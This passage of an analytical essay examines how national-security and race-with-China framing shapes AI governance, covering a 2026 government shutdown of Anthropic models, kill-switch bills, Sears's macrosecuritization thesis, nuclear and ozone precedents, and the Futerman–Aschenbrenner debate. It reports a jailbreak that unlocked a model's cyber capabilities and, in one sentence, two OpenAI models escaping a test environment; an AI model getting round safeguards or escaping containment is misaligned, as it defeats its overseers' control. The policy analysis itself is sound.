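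The security argument also failed in its biggest test in Congress that year. Supporters of a ten-year ban on state AI regulation warned that America would lose the AI arms race without it. The House passed the ban in May 2025, but it never became law. Abiri calls the security argument against regulation "nearly irresistible", but this episode looks much more like what securitization theorists would call a failed move. China is also an awkward example for him. He argues that Beijing loosened its 2023 rules on generative AI to help its companies compete, but the government still made them file their algorithms with it and undergo security assessments.

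None of this evidence is experimental, so the quotations from senators and companies can't establish whether race framing itself lowers public support for regulation. To test that, researchers would need to show some people a message about beating China and others a neutral message about the same rule, then compare their answers.

Security framing may also affect who decides how much risk is acceptable. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) discuss this question using the work of Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later pioneered risk analysis for nuclear power. Starr thought engineers in a democracy should estimate risks and let society decide which to accept. For nuclear power, he recommended an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, which he considered similar to the risks of everyday life.

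Khlaaf and Myers West argue that no legislature or international body has settled on a comparable limit for AI, and that AI companies have filled that gap. They say the companies use a supposed arms race with China to justify military use of unreliable systems, at a level of risk that established safety standards would rule out. They make the same complaint about "AI safety" organizations, which they accuse of relying on speculative existential risks and using engineering terms such as "safety case" too loosely. This criticism is awkward for critics of an AI race, many of whom come from those organizations.

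The historical comparison also complicates the crowding-out claim. Starr worked out his limits during a nuclear arms race, and he thought President Truman had been right to bomb Japan. Rivalry with the Soviet Union evidently didn't stop American institutions from setting strict limits on civilian nuclear risk. If the race with China is having a different effect, something besides rivalry must explain it. One likely explanation is that regulators and elected representatives took part in the nuclear decisions, while no public body has the same role in AI.

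### The June 2026 shutdown

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of trusted partners could use it, for defensive cybersecurity.

Three days later, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes an order to cut off access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it turned both models off for everyone.

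The order followed a report about a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. Rasser (2026) writes in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that Amazon's security researchers had reportedly found the jailbreak, and that Amazon's chief executive passed the findings to the treasury secretary. A 24-hour scramble followed, ending in the order.

The two sides disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives the government's version, as told by David Sacks, the former White House AI czar. Sacks said that the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, that Anthropic refused, and that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reported that Amazon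 and five other companies had found a workaround that gave access to the more advanced model's full cyber abilities.

Anthropic replied that the technique had uncovered a few minor, already known software flaws. It said in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws. Fable 5 had also shown how to exploit one of them, which Anthropic said every other model it tested could do too. These claims are specific enough for outsiders to check, but they come from the company whose product was at stake. In late July, Rasser still considered it unclear whether any third party had validated the original findings.

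The government eased the controls in stages. On 26 June it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for a set of American organizations, more than 100 according to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. It lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also refused more harmless coding requests.

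Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most powerful models, staff to work alongside official evaluators, and computing power for government testing. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the two sides had been working to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, a different sense of the word from the one AI safety researchers use.

### The legal basis

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which lets the department privately tell a company that it now needs a licence to export something. The requirement applies at once, without public consultation. The department had often used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China.

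Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies two problems with the letter. One concerns the rule that Commerce cited, which covers military-intelligence uses in specific countries, including China and Russia. But the order covered foreigners from every country, and Commerce didn't say which military-intelligence uses it had in mind.

The other problem is whether Anthropic exported anything. Under American law, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it to that person's home country, but only if someone "releases" the technology. People who use Fable 5 send prompts and get answers without seeing its weights, the numbers that make up the model. The Commerce Department has previously said that potential access alone isn't a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

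The government's best reply is probably to point to distillation, in which someone sends a model a huge number of questions and uses the answers to train a copy. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese labs of doing this. But the same rules don't count sharing software in its finished, machine-readable form as a release, even though a determined engineer can work backwards from it to the source code.

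Rozenshtein was somewhat more sympathetic to the government. He called the legal framework plausible and suggested that some of a model's answers might count as controlled technology if they helped someone build a cyberweapon. But he thought a ban on all foreign use would need proof that Anthropic's safeguards were inadequate, which was the point in dispute. He also noted that the House had passed a bill in January to bring remote access under export controls, which suggests that many lawmakers thought existing law didn't cover it. An Anthropic customer, Legion LegalTech, sued on 23 June.

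### What the shutdown restrained

Several groups criticized the order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* called the order's breadth unprecedented and contrasted it with the administration's "hands off" approach to exporting AI models. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, noted that the AI Action Plan had promised to free companies from "bureaucratic red tape". In AI Village's *On Fable and Export Controls*, a group of security practitioners accepted that governments may regulate AI companies but asked for a more transparent process.

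Many also suspected that a grudge against Anthropic lay behind the June order. Earlier in 2026 the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let the department use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. The secretary of defense publicly celebrated the June order when it came. Steptoe reported that Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy for Trump, couldn't tell whether the order was "lawfare against Anthropic in particular or extreme national-security hawkery".

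Whatever the motive, the order is a counterexample to the simplest version of the crowding-out claim. Officials who often spoke of a race with China shut down a leading American developer's best models without waiting for China to do the same. They gave up some commercial advantage, and perhaps some confidence in American AI companies, because of a security concern.

But the restraint was narrow. The government worried that hostile people would misuse the models, so it moved to keep foreigners from accessing them. It didn't order Anthropic to stop training more powerful models or ask whether Anthropic could keep control of the ones it had. Rozenshtein warned that controls on the models themselves could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. For people mainly worried about loss of control, the benefits were a better filter and some promises about government testing. The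 episode shows that security framing can slow the release of a model, but it gives little reason to think that such framing would slow the development of ASI.

The government's actions fit the theory rather well. It moved quickly and in private, gave the company few details of its concern, and skipped its normal rulemaking procedure. Neither Congress nor the public had a chance to accept or reject the measure beforehand. But the secrecy didn't last long. Bloomberg published the letter within four days, lawyers and security experts criticized it openly, and the government backed down in under three weeks. Wæver's worry that elites can simply declare something a security problem seems only partly right here.

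Government influence over releases extended beyond the Anthropic dispute. DW reported that OpenAI had also been under pressure to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. According to Steptoe, OpenAI launched the top version to about 20 White House-approved organizations. The list was secret, and organizations could not apply to join it. OpenAI objected that this kind of process shouldn't become "the long-term default".

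### From discretion to law

Most of the critics accepted that the government should have some power over dangerous models. Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process that was transparent, fair and "grounded in technical facts". Amodei had called for such a power days before the order, with protection against political favouritism. Rasser proposed that Congress create an agency to review the security of every leading developer's models, with emergency powers proportionate to the problem. He answered the objection that industry would capture such an agency by saying that, in the June episode, one company's unvalidated claims had already determined what happened to another's product.

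In September 2026, Trump and leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. In *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), Reuters reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. The administration had campaigned against AI regulation but was now asking for some of the tools regulators use, without a statute to enforce them.

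Members of Congress have proposed going further. The table compares four of their bills, using Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) and Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026).

| Bill | Who would be in charge | Main powers |
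|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Department of Homeland Security | Order a slowdown or shutdown after a serious incident, such as a loss of control, or unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or does $100 million in damage |
| FRONTIER Act | A regulator in the Commerce Department, with independent auditors | Evaluate models and block dangerous ones, but without binding federal safety standards |
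| MONITOR Act | A regulator in the Commerce Department | Approve advanced models before release |
| SAFE AI Act (a discussion draft) | A regulator in the Commerce Department | Place government evaluators inside AI companies and limit how fast capabilities grow |

The sponsors of the AI Kill Switch Act treat the AI system itself as a possible threat. Two House members, a Democrat and a Republican, introduced it in July, days after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment. Lawmakers can evidently use security language about loss of control as well as about China. But the bill would let the department act only after an incident, which may be too late if the system is powerful enough. The draft SAFE AI Act comes closer to what many AI safety researchers want, since it could slow development before anything goes wrong.

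The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act argue nearly the opposite about security. They say AI governance should not be "buried inside the national security apparatus" and would give the job to a civilian department and independent auditors. This is close to what Wæver means by desecuritization. They still consider the danger serious, but they want ordinary institutions to deal with it.

Choosing between these bills means deciding who should have the power to stop a model, what evidence they need and how a company can appeal. Fidler and Kristoffersen (2026) caution in *A Warning for Frontier AI Model Governance* that people in this debate can use the word "cybersecurity" as a substitute for reasoning about such choices. The June order illustrates this. The jailbreak showed that Fable 5 had a security flaw, as all software does. Officials still needed to establish whether the flaw gave attackers anything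 they couldn't get elsewhere, whether a worldwide shutdown was proportionate, and why other companies' models should be treated differently. Rozenshtein reported that the government had no plans to restrict models with comparable abilities.

An earlier Lawfare article on Mythos warned that, without preparation, a sudden jump in capabilities might leave officials able only to crack down or accept it. Laws passed in advance would give them other options. As of 4 December 2026, Congress had passed none of the four bills, so a future administration facing another alarming model would still have to rely on export controls, private pressure and companies' voluntary commitments.

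## Securing the nation or securing humanity

The sponsors of the AI Kill Switch Act treat AI itself as a possible threat, while the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission worries that China will reach AGI first. Both use the language of security, but their different fears lead them to want different measures. Many critics of racing think this difference matters more than whether anyone calls AI a security issue. They contrast national securitization, which aims to protect the nation, usually against another state, with humanity macrosecuritization, which aims to protect everyone, usually through mutual restraint.

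The word "macrosecuritization" comes from Buzan and Wæver's *Macrosecuritisation and security constellations* (2009). Until then, their theory had concentrated on the middle level of world politics, where states and similar groups see each other as friends or enemies. They had paid less attention to global threats, partly because it is hard to find an audience for them. A macrosecuritization takes place above the middle level, so the referent object (the thing to be protected) might be a civilization, a political creed such as socialism, or humanity.

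Thinking about security on a larger scale than the nation doesn't guarantee restraint. In the Cold War, each bloc claimed to defend a way of life that was good for everyone, and each prepared to destroy the other with nuclear weapons. But the conflict also kept some regional rivalries in check, because governments ranked them below the larger contest. Gideon Futerman, who wrote *Against Aschenbrenner* as Deogin, thinks a shared fear of AGI might restrain the rivalry between America and China in a similar way.

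### Sears's thesis

Futerman takes his historical evidence from Nathan Sears, a political scientist who asked why states keep failing to act against dangers to all humanity. Sears defended his doctoral thesis at the University of Toronto in October 2022, according to Lecavalier and Stiles (2023). He died in a fire in Montreal five months later, aged 35, before he could turn the thesis into a book.

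The abstract, which friends reprinted in *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, focuses its explanation on the great powers. No world body has the authority to declare an emergency on humanity's behalf, so the outcome depends on whether the great powers agree that one exists. They may see a technology as a danger to everyone that requires states to restrain themselves together, or they may see the danger as a rival getting it first. When the second view prevails, they fear "the Other" more than the existential threat and put national power ahead of human survival.

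Sears thought that three conditions influence which story wins:

- how stable the distribution of power between states is
- how powerful the domestic groups promoting each story are, and what their interests are
- what political leaders believe about the threats they face.

He called the bad outcome "macrosecuritization failure". It occurs when someone with a reasonable claim to be heard presents an issue as an existential threat to humanity and proposes extraordinary action, but states don't do enough to reduce or neutralize the danger.

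The thesis covers ten cases, three of them at length: atomic energy from 1942 to 1946, biological weapons from 1968 to 1972, and AI from 2014. The table gives the outcome of each. Futerman counts four as at least partial successes and atomic energy as a failure that began well.

| Case | Outcome |
|---|---|
| International control of atomic energy | Failure after a promising start. The United States and the Soviet Union could not agree, and both built huge arsenals |
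| Nuclear proliferation | Partial success. Most countries have promised not to build nuclear weapons, but nine have them |
| Biological weapons | Partial success. A 1972 convention bans them, but it has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly broke it |
| Ozone hole | Partial success. Countries phased out nearly all the chemicals responsible |
| Nuclear winter (smoke from burning cities blocking sunlight worldwide) | Partial success. Both superpowers later made deep cuts in their arsenals, for several reasons |
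| Global warming | Governments signed a convention in 1992, but emissions kept rising |
| Prohibition of nuclear weapons | A treaty took effect in 2021, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it |
| Artificial intelligence | No treaty limits how capable AI systems may become |
| Climate emergency | Many governments declared an emergency, but few took emergency measures |
| Biodiversity loss | Governments fully met none of the 20 global targets they had set for 2020 |

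### The Baruch Plan

The failure to put atomic energy under international control is the case AI researchers discuss most. The physicist Niels Bohr appealed to Churchill and Roosevelt for such control during the war, before anyone had tested a bomb. In January 1946 the United Nations General Assembly used its first resolution to set up a commission to work towards eliminating atomic weapons.

American officials then had to work out how control could work in practice. A committee under Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, and David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power company, reported in March 1946. Its members doubted that inspectors could reliably catch a country diverting uranium from power stations to bombs. They proposed giving an international authority control of the raw materials and a monopoly on every dangerous activity. Any national uranium mine or enrichment plant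 would itself be a violation, and other countries would have time to react.

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present a version of this plan to the United Nations in June 1946. Baruch added swift punishment for violators, which the great powers could not veto. The United States would give up its bombs only in the last stage, once the system was working. Five days later, the Soviet Union proposed that countries first ban the bomb and destroy existing stocks, then settle the details of control. It also insisted on keeping its veto. On 1 July, while the talks were still at an early stage, the United States tested an atomic bomb in the Pacific. The commission approved the American approach at the end of December, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan could not work without Soviet consent. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

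Both governments said they wanted to protect humanity, and neither would accept a period in which the other was safer. This fits Sears's account well. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), researchers mostly draw cautionary lessons from the episode. One is that a rival will not see a plan as fair if it locks in another country's technological advantage.

Aschenbrenner's proposal for China has the same problem. He wants the United States to offer a deal only once it is clearly winning, and the deal would require China to give up superintelligence. Weakness might not make China accept an offer it thought unfair. The Soviet Union was much weaker than the United States in 1946, and it chose to build a bomb instead of accepting the American offer.

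The case is less helpful for judging whether a different story would have changed the outcome. *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, which summarizes a paper building on Sears's work, describes Truman as only half persuaded that the bomb threatened humanity. Stalin seems never to have considered the idea. He had also ordered a crash programme in August 1945, before Baruch had any role. A more generous American offer might have helped, but Stalin showed no sign of wanting international control on any terms America could accept.

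Futerman sees one reason for optimism in the comparison. The Soviet Union refused to stop building a bomb while the United States already had one. Nobody has superintelligence yet, so neither side would have to give up an existing weapon, and neither can be sure of winning the race. He also notes that diplomats drew up and negotiated the Baruch Plan in about a year, so a serious attempt need not take decades, although the plan also failed in that time. In *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021), Zaidi and Dafoe note that many of the 1940s proposals began with the dual nature of nuclear energy, as a source of both power and destruction. AI has the same dual nature, and any country that gave up a dangerous system would fear losing its benefits too.

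### The ozone layer

The ozone case went much better. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone layer, which blocks ultraviolet radiation. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, but other countries moved more slowly and the industry disputed the science. In 1985 British researchers reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica that was far more severe than anyone had predicted.

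Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987. At first it required them only to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s. But they had designed the treaty so they could tighten it as the evidence improved, and in 1990 they agreed to a complete phase-out. Poorer countries got extra time and a fund to help pay for substitutes. Members restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, so a country could not easily profit by refusing to join. Every member of the United Nations eventually ratified the protocol, and scientists expect the ozone layer over most of the world to recover by about 2040.

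Scientists mattered, since nobody would have known about the problem without them. But it isn't clear that securitization contributed much. Governments set timetables, granted exemptions, reviewed the evidence every few years and haggled over money. That looks much more like what Corry calls riskification, or simply ordinary politics, than an emergency.

National interests also aligned with humanity's. American officials estimated that the benefits of fewer skin cancers would far exceed the costs of replacing CFCs. DuPont, the largest producer, began supporting international limits in 1986 and was well placed to sell the substitutes. Above all, CFCs were not weapons. Continuing to use them in secret would have given a country cheaper refrigerators, but Aschenbrenner thinks a country that secretly kept building ASI might be able to disarm its rivals.

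### How far the cases support the thesis

The ten cases overlap a lot. Four concern nuclear weapons and two concern the climate, so there are only six separate dangers. Largely the same great powers took part in all of them, often in the same decades. The sample also includes only issues that somebody tried to present as a threat to humanity. It would leave out any danger that governments quietly dealt with before anyone raised an alarm, which would make the record of ordinary politics look worse than it is.

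The outcomes are also hard to classify. A response counts as a failure if it isn't "sufficient", and scholars can reasonably disagree about what would be. Futerman, for example, lists biological weapons as a partial success, while Sears's abstract includes them among three studies of "macrosecuritization (failure)". Both descriptions are defensible, because the Biological Weapons Convention made the weapons illegal and disreputable but didn't prevent the Soviet Union from running a vast secret programme. E-International Relations has published a broader complaint that scholars of securitization have never settled on a coherent methodology.

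Futerman's use of the definition creates a further problem. He writes that if national securitization leads to macrosecuritization failure, it is dangerous by definition, because failure means that the danger remains. That is true, but someone still has to show empirically that national securitization caused the failure.

The alternative explanation is that interests caused both. A government that expects to gain from a weapon will probably build it and also describe its rival as the real threat. The partial successes fit this explanation at least as well as they fit Sears's. President Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, during the Cold War and before any treaty required it, partly because his advisers thought they added little to a country with nuclear weapons. The nuclear powers had an interest in stopping other countries from getting nuclear weapons. In both cases great-power rivalry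 continued, but the great powers gave up little by accepting restraint.

Sears's own conditions partly support this. Two of them, the distribution of power and the interests of domestic groups, are material facts that exist before anyone tells a story. If they largely determine which story wins, a better essay will not change very much. His third condition, leaders' beliefs, leaves more room for persuasion. Truman half-believed in the danger, and this is perhaps the best example of a chance to persuade that somebody might have used.

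Uchaev and Kvartalnov offer a different explanation for the same failures in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, which examines the atomic talks of the 1940s and the climate talks of 1987 to 1992. They argue that policymakers in a world of sovereign states tend to "eternalize" global threats, which roughly means treating them as permanent conditions.

The lock-in paper also emphasizes time, but it gives more weight to self-interest. When scientists invented the atomic bomb, there was no consensus that it threatened humanity. By the time people widely recognized the danger, institutions had formed around nuclear weapons, and the weapons had become hard to remove. Deterrence also seems to make major wars less frequent, but if it ever fails, the resulting war would be far worse. People alive today get most of the benefit while future generations bear much of the risk, so each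 generation has a reason to keep relying on deterrence, even if no leader is especially hostile to a rival. The same could apply to AI if each new model looked profitable and only slightly dangerous. On this account, presenting AI as a matter of humanity's security instead of national security would not be enough, because people also discount dangers that seem remote.

There are also reasons to doubt that humanity is the right thing to secure. *The Tower of Babel Revisited*, a law article, argues that nation-states are better placed to deal with existential threats because their leaders are more accountable than global bodies, and that a global sovereign could itself endanger humanity's future. In *Existential security*, Hobson and Corry (2023) credit Sears with one of the first systematic attempts to connect security with existential risk, but they ask in their subtitle whether the result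 would be "safeguarding humanity or globalising power". Sears's cases do not resolve this question, because no great power has ever handed a dangerous technology to a world authority.

The thesis is therefore much better at showing a recurring pattern than at explaining it. In the case that most resembles a race for ASI, the great powers put national advantage first and ended up with tens of thousands of nuclear weapons. This history is a good reason to worry about racing, but it doesn't show that race rhetoric caused that outcome.

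### Against Aschenbrenner

Futerman published his essay in July 2024, a month after *Situational Awareness* came out. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. When national securitization prevails, great powers tend to fail to deal with threats to humanity.
2. *Situational Awareness* is a work of national securitization.
3. If influential people accept it, it will help to create the race it describes.
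4. A government that has entered the race will struggle to use its lead to slow down.
5. Treating AGI as a threat to humanity, or leaving it to ordinary politics, would keep safer options open.

He concludes that Aschenbrenner's essay is dangerous and that the AI safety community should oppose its framing.

Futerman supports the second premise with word counts. Aschenbrenner uses "national security" 31 times and "humanity" six times. Of his seven uses of "existential", only one unambiguously refers to the danger AGI poses to humanity, while three refer to an "existential race" with China. Futerman also notes that two of the three tenets of Aschenbrenner's "AGI realism" concern American security and leadership, and only the third, a warning not to "screw it up", could be about humanity. The scenario that worries Aschenbrenner most is one in which China or another adversary steals an automated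 AI researcher just before the intelligence explosion.

The word counts are a crude measure, because Aschenbrenner gives a whole chapter to aligning superintelligence and can discuss losing control of it at length without using the word "humanity". But the quotations are hard to dismiss. Aschenbrenner does want to protect everyone, by making sure that America wins. Futerman anticipates this defence and compares it to the Cold War, when people who believed in universal ideals still behaved like national rivals.

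The third premise is that predicting the Project could be self-fulfilling. Aschenbrenner says he is mainly predicting it, but Congress would have to fund it and officials would have to run it, and they will do so only if they come to believe something like his argument. Similarly, a forecast that China and America are bound to race may persuade each of them to start. Futerman adds that if AGI turns out to cost ten or a hundred times more than Aschenbrenner expects, only a government could afford it. In that case, AGI would take much longer to arrive without national securitization, and a pause would simply mean not spending an enormous amount of money.

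The US government still hasn't authorized the Project, so the self-fulfilling prophecy has not yet come true. But private companies have come much closer to superintelligence than Futerman's argument about cost would suggest, without having to persuade Congress to pay for it. Keeping AI away from the national security establishment would not by itself delay superintelligence much.

The fourth premise challenges Aschenbrenner's plan to build a lead and then give up part of it to work on safety. To build the lead, the government would have to convince people that supremacy in AI is essential to national survival, and it would later have to convince them that a delay was acceptable. Futerman thinks it would need to desecuritize AI when the stakes seemed highest. He also points out that security establishments easily believe they are in a race when they aren't, as American officials did when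 they imagined a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union. A government that made the same mistake about AI wouldn't know it had a lead to use for safety.

This is a strong argument, although "struggle" is more accurate than "fail", because a government might pause for national security reasons if it feared losing control of its own weapon. Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*, notes that the two kinds of security are often intertwined, since a nation can't survive the collapse of civilization. Futerman makes an exception for cases where people see AGI itself as the threat. The June 2026 order against Fable 5 was not one of them, since officials were worried about foreign access.

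On the fifth premise, Futerman thinks a national race would close off a moratorium, a single international project, and possibly the policies in which companies promise to hold back models until they have adequate safeguards. He accuses Aschenbrenner of circular reasoning for dismissing a pause as "clearly" not the way, basing his realism on that dismissal, and then using that realism to argue against a pause. Futerman also argues that if superintelligence could break nuclear deterrence, rivals might go to war to stop it, an argument he later developed with Corin Katzke.

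### Clare's objection and Futerman's reply

Stephen Clare replied two days later in the comments on the Effective Altruism Forum, where Futerman had posted the essay. He objected that Futerman presents a choice between two narratives and leaves out incentives. If each side can gain a decisive advantage by breaking an agreement, and both know this, they may race regardless of which narrative they adopt. Clare quoted the passage in which Aschenbrenner makes this "breakout" argument against a treaty.

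Clare also thought Futerman had misread Aschenbrenner's motives. He pointed out that Aschenbrenner denies that his case depends on American values being better. Clare read the case as depending on the empirical claims that cooperation is unstable and that an American lead makes a free and experimental future more likely. He argued that a critic has to show that these claims are wrong, and can't simply say that Aschenbrenner chose the wrong narrative.

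Futerman admitted that he had missed the passage about treaties, but said Aschenbrenner hadn't adequately justified its argument, which relies on a particular view of how states behave. Under another view, defensive realism, states mainly want to be safe and don't seek dominance for its own sake, so they might well prefer a stable balance to a race that neither could be sure of winning. Futerman also said that national securitization would have the same effects even if it were done for the sake of humanity. He doubted that the American security establishment had a good record of preserving the pluralism that Aschenbrenner values.

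He also concedes that his argument will not convince someone who firmly believes that cooperation is very difficult, that alignment is fairly easy, and that an American lead is what matters most for a good future. He considers those assumptions controversial and thinks Aschenbrenner did far too little to defend them.

Clare replied that he too found Aschenbrenner far too dismissive of international cooperation. But he wanted the risks of securitization compared with those of cooperation, since a failed attempt at cooperation could spread dangerous technology or help entrench authoritarian governments.

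Clare is right that incentives matter, and Futerman's essay underrates them. The historical cases support Clare, since governments gave up CFCs and biological weapons when they had little to lose by doing so, and kept nuclear weapons when they thought their survival depended on them.

But incentives and narratives are harder to separate for ASI than for most technologies. In 1946 both governments knew what an atomic bomb could do. Nobody knows whether ASI would give its owner a decisive military advantage, how long a lead would last, or whether the owner could control it. Leaders will act on their beliefs about these questions, which come partly from essays like Aschenbrenner's. They have a strong incentive to cheat on a treaty if they think the winner gets a decisive advantage, but much less if they think the winner probably loses control, even if they care only about their own country.

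The third and fourth premises hold in a weaker form. The way influential people describe ASI can change what governments believe they would gain by racing, and a government that has justified a race as a matter of survival will find it harder to pause. The first premise is suggestive at best. Futerman doesn't establish that an agreement would hold, so Clare's request for a comparison still applies. Another commenter, Seth Herd, agreed that Aschenbrenner had not shown racing to be the inevitable conclusion, but didn't think the opposite conclusion was inevitable either.

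### Scientists and insiders

If beliefs about ASI matter this much, it also matters whom governments believe. Politicians can't judge whether a new technology might kill everyone, so they rely on experts, who may become securitizing actors without holding any office. Futerman notes that expert communities have presented climate change, nuclear winter and the ozone hole as threats to humanity, with varying success.

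Aschenbrenner compares his circle to "Szilard and Oppenheimer and Teller", the physicists Leo Szilard, J. Robert Oppenheimer and Edward Teller. Futerman thinks the comparison is more revealing than Aschenbrenner intended:

- **Szilard** helped to start the American bomb programme. He drafted the 1939 letter, signed by Albert Einstein, that warned Roosevelt about a possible German bomb. In July 1945 he organized a petition urging Truman not to use the bomb on Japan without first making surrender terms public. It had no visible effect.
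- **Oppenheimer** directed the laboratory that designed the bomb, then did much of the thinking behind the Acheson-Lilienthal proposals. He later opposed a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb, and the government revoked his security clearance in 1954.
- **Teller** pushed for the hydrogen bomb and remained influential for decades. Futerman, citing the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, says Teller helped to get false claims about Soviet capabilities accepted during the 1980s debate over "Star Wars", President Reagan's missile defence plan.

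Officials listened to Szilard and Oppenheimer when they offered the country a weapon, and much less when they asked for restraint. Teller, who continued to offer weapons, remained influential. These three careers suggest, but can't prove, that experts have more power to start a national programme than to direct it afterwards.

Futerman blames this partly on timing, saying the physicists took up the cause of humanity only after the Manhattan Project had ended, when they had lost much of their access. That isn't quite right, since Bohr and Szilard both appealed before the bombing of Hiroshima. But by then the programme was well under way and its leaders had little reason to listen.

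Futerman was more hopeful about AI safety researchers in 2024. They had money and could work on the problem full time, and some already held influential positions. Jason Matheny, for example, headed the research organization RAND, and Paul Christiano worked at the US government's AI Safety Institute. Futerman also thought their task was easier than climate scientists' because a moratorium on AGI would directly affect far fewer people than giving up fossil fuels, and because the AI companies had already publicly admitted that their products might pose an existential risk, so they could not easily deny it later.

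That admission became much more prominent in September 2026. On 8 September Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced on X that he was resigning from Anthropic. He accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He wrote that many people at OpenAI had not really absorbed the stakes, while people at Anthropic understood them but believed they had to get there first because no one else would act responsibly. Aschenbrenner makes the same argument about America.

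Coxon's posts had most of the elements of a securitizing move on behalf of humanity. He had standing as an insider, said everyone's lives were at stake, and proposed an exceptional measure. He thought recent incidents had made it more feasible for American labs to agree to slow down. He suggested that preventing a global race might require countries to take actions with significant downsides, such as a temporary ban on improving AI capabilities.

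His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). Nikitas (2026), in *Ο 27χρονος Τζέικομπ Κόξον που εγκατέλειψε την Anthropic πετώντας «βόμβες»*, counted nine other scientists who had quit and issued warnings about AI. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, wrote that this resignation was different because important staff who remained at Anthropic publicly agreed with him. One was Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science work. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%, and said that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

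Four days after the resignation, Amodei published an essay arguing that the industry should slow down. Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed its general direction within hours. In *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About*, Mok (2026) accepted that the concern was real but warned against ignoring the executives' financial and political interests. He also noted that the experts relied on personal estimates of the risk, which tend to reinforce the views of people already worried.

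The estimates are a weakness because Floyd would allow securitization only if the threat is sufficiently probable, and nobody can check a figure like Hubinger's against past cases. Aschenbrenner's claims about decisive military advantage have the same weakness, so this is not a reason to prefer his account. Coxon and Hubinger are more credible witnesses in one respect, because their warnings count against their current or former employers rather than a foreign rival.

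Whether Coxon's move succeeded depends on which audience matters. He persuaded some colleagues and reached a vast public, and the heads of several companies said they wanted to slow down. But only governments could impose a ban that covered both China and America, and they have not done so. Part of his complaint could even support the case for a government-run race. Coxon wrote that a gamble of this size should not start in "a private company's Slack", its staff chat software. Aschenbrenner also thinks the decision is too important for private companies, but he concludes that the government should take over.

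## The Manhattan Project analogy and the claim that a race is on

Aschenbrenner's model for a government takeover is the Manhattan Project, and American officials have also taken up the comparison. The Department of Energy posted on X that "AI is the next Manhattan Project, and THE UNITED STATES WILL WIN", as quoted in Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?*. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, notes that writers have likened AI to more than fifty things, including electricity and contact with extraterrestrials, but that the nuclear comparison appears to have become the dominant one. People who want to restrain AI also use it when they look to the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty for ideas. Gibbons finds the comparison helpful when it draws attention to the danger of giving individuals enormous responsibility.

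Anyone who calls for a new Manhattan Project is claiming that a government can build AGI quickly if it spends enough, and that an enemy is trying to build it too. Either claim could be true without the other.

### How well the analogy fits

The US Army took charge of the atomic bomb project in the summer of 1942. At its peak the project employed about 125,000 people and cost 0.4% of America's gross domestic product (GDP). It enriched uranium in Tennessee, made plutonium in Washington State and designed the bombs at Los Alamos in New Mexico. On 16 July 1945 it tested a plutonium bomb in the desert, and three weeks later the United States bombed Hiroshima.

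| Feature | Manhattan Project | AGI | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A defined goal | A bomb that explodes | Skill at nearly all cognitive tasks, with no agreed test | Poorly |
| One state customer | The US Army | Companies that sell to the public, businesses and governments | Not at present |
| Secrecy | Most workers and most of Congress did not know the purpose | Companies keep their best methods secret but sell access to the results | Partly |
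| Scarce materials | Enriched uranium and plutonium | Advanced chips and electric power | Well for training a model, badly for copying one |
| A known enemy programme | Germany, which had already decided against a crash programme | China, whose aims are in dispute | In dispute |
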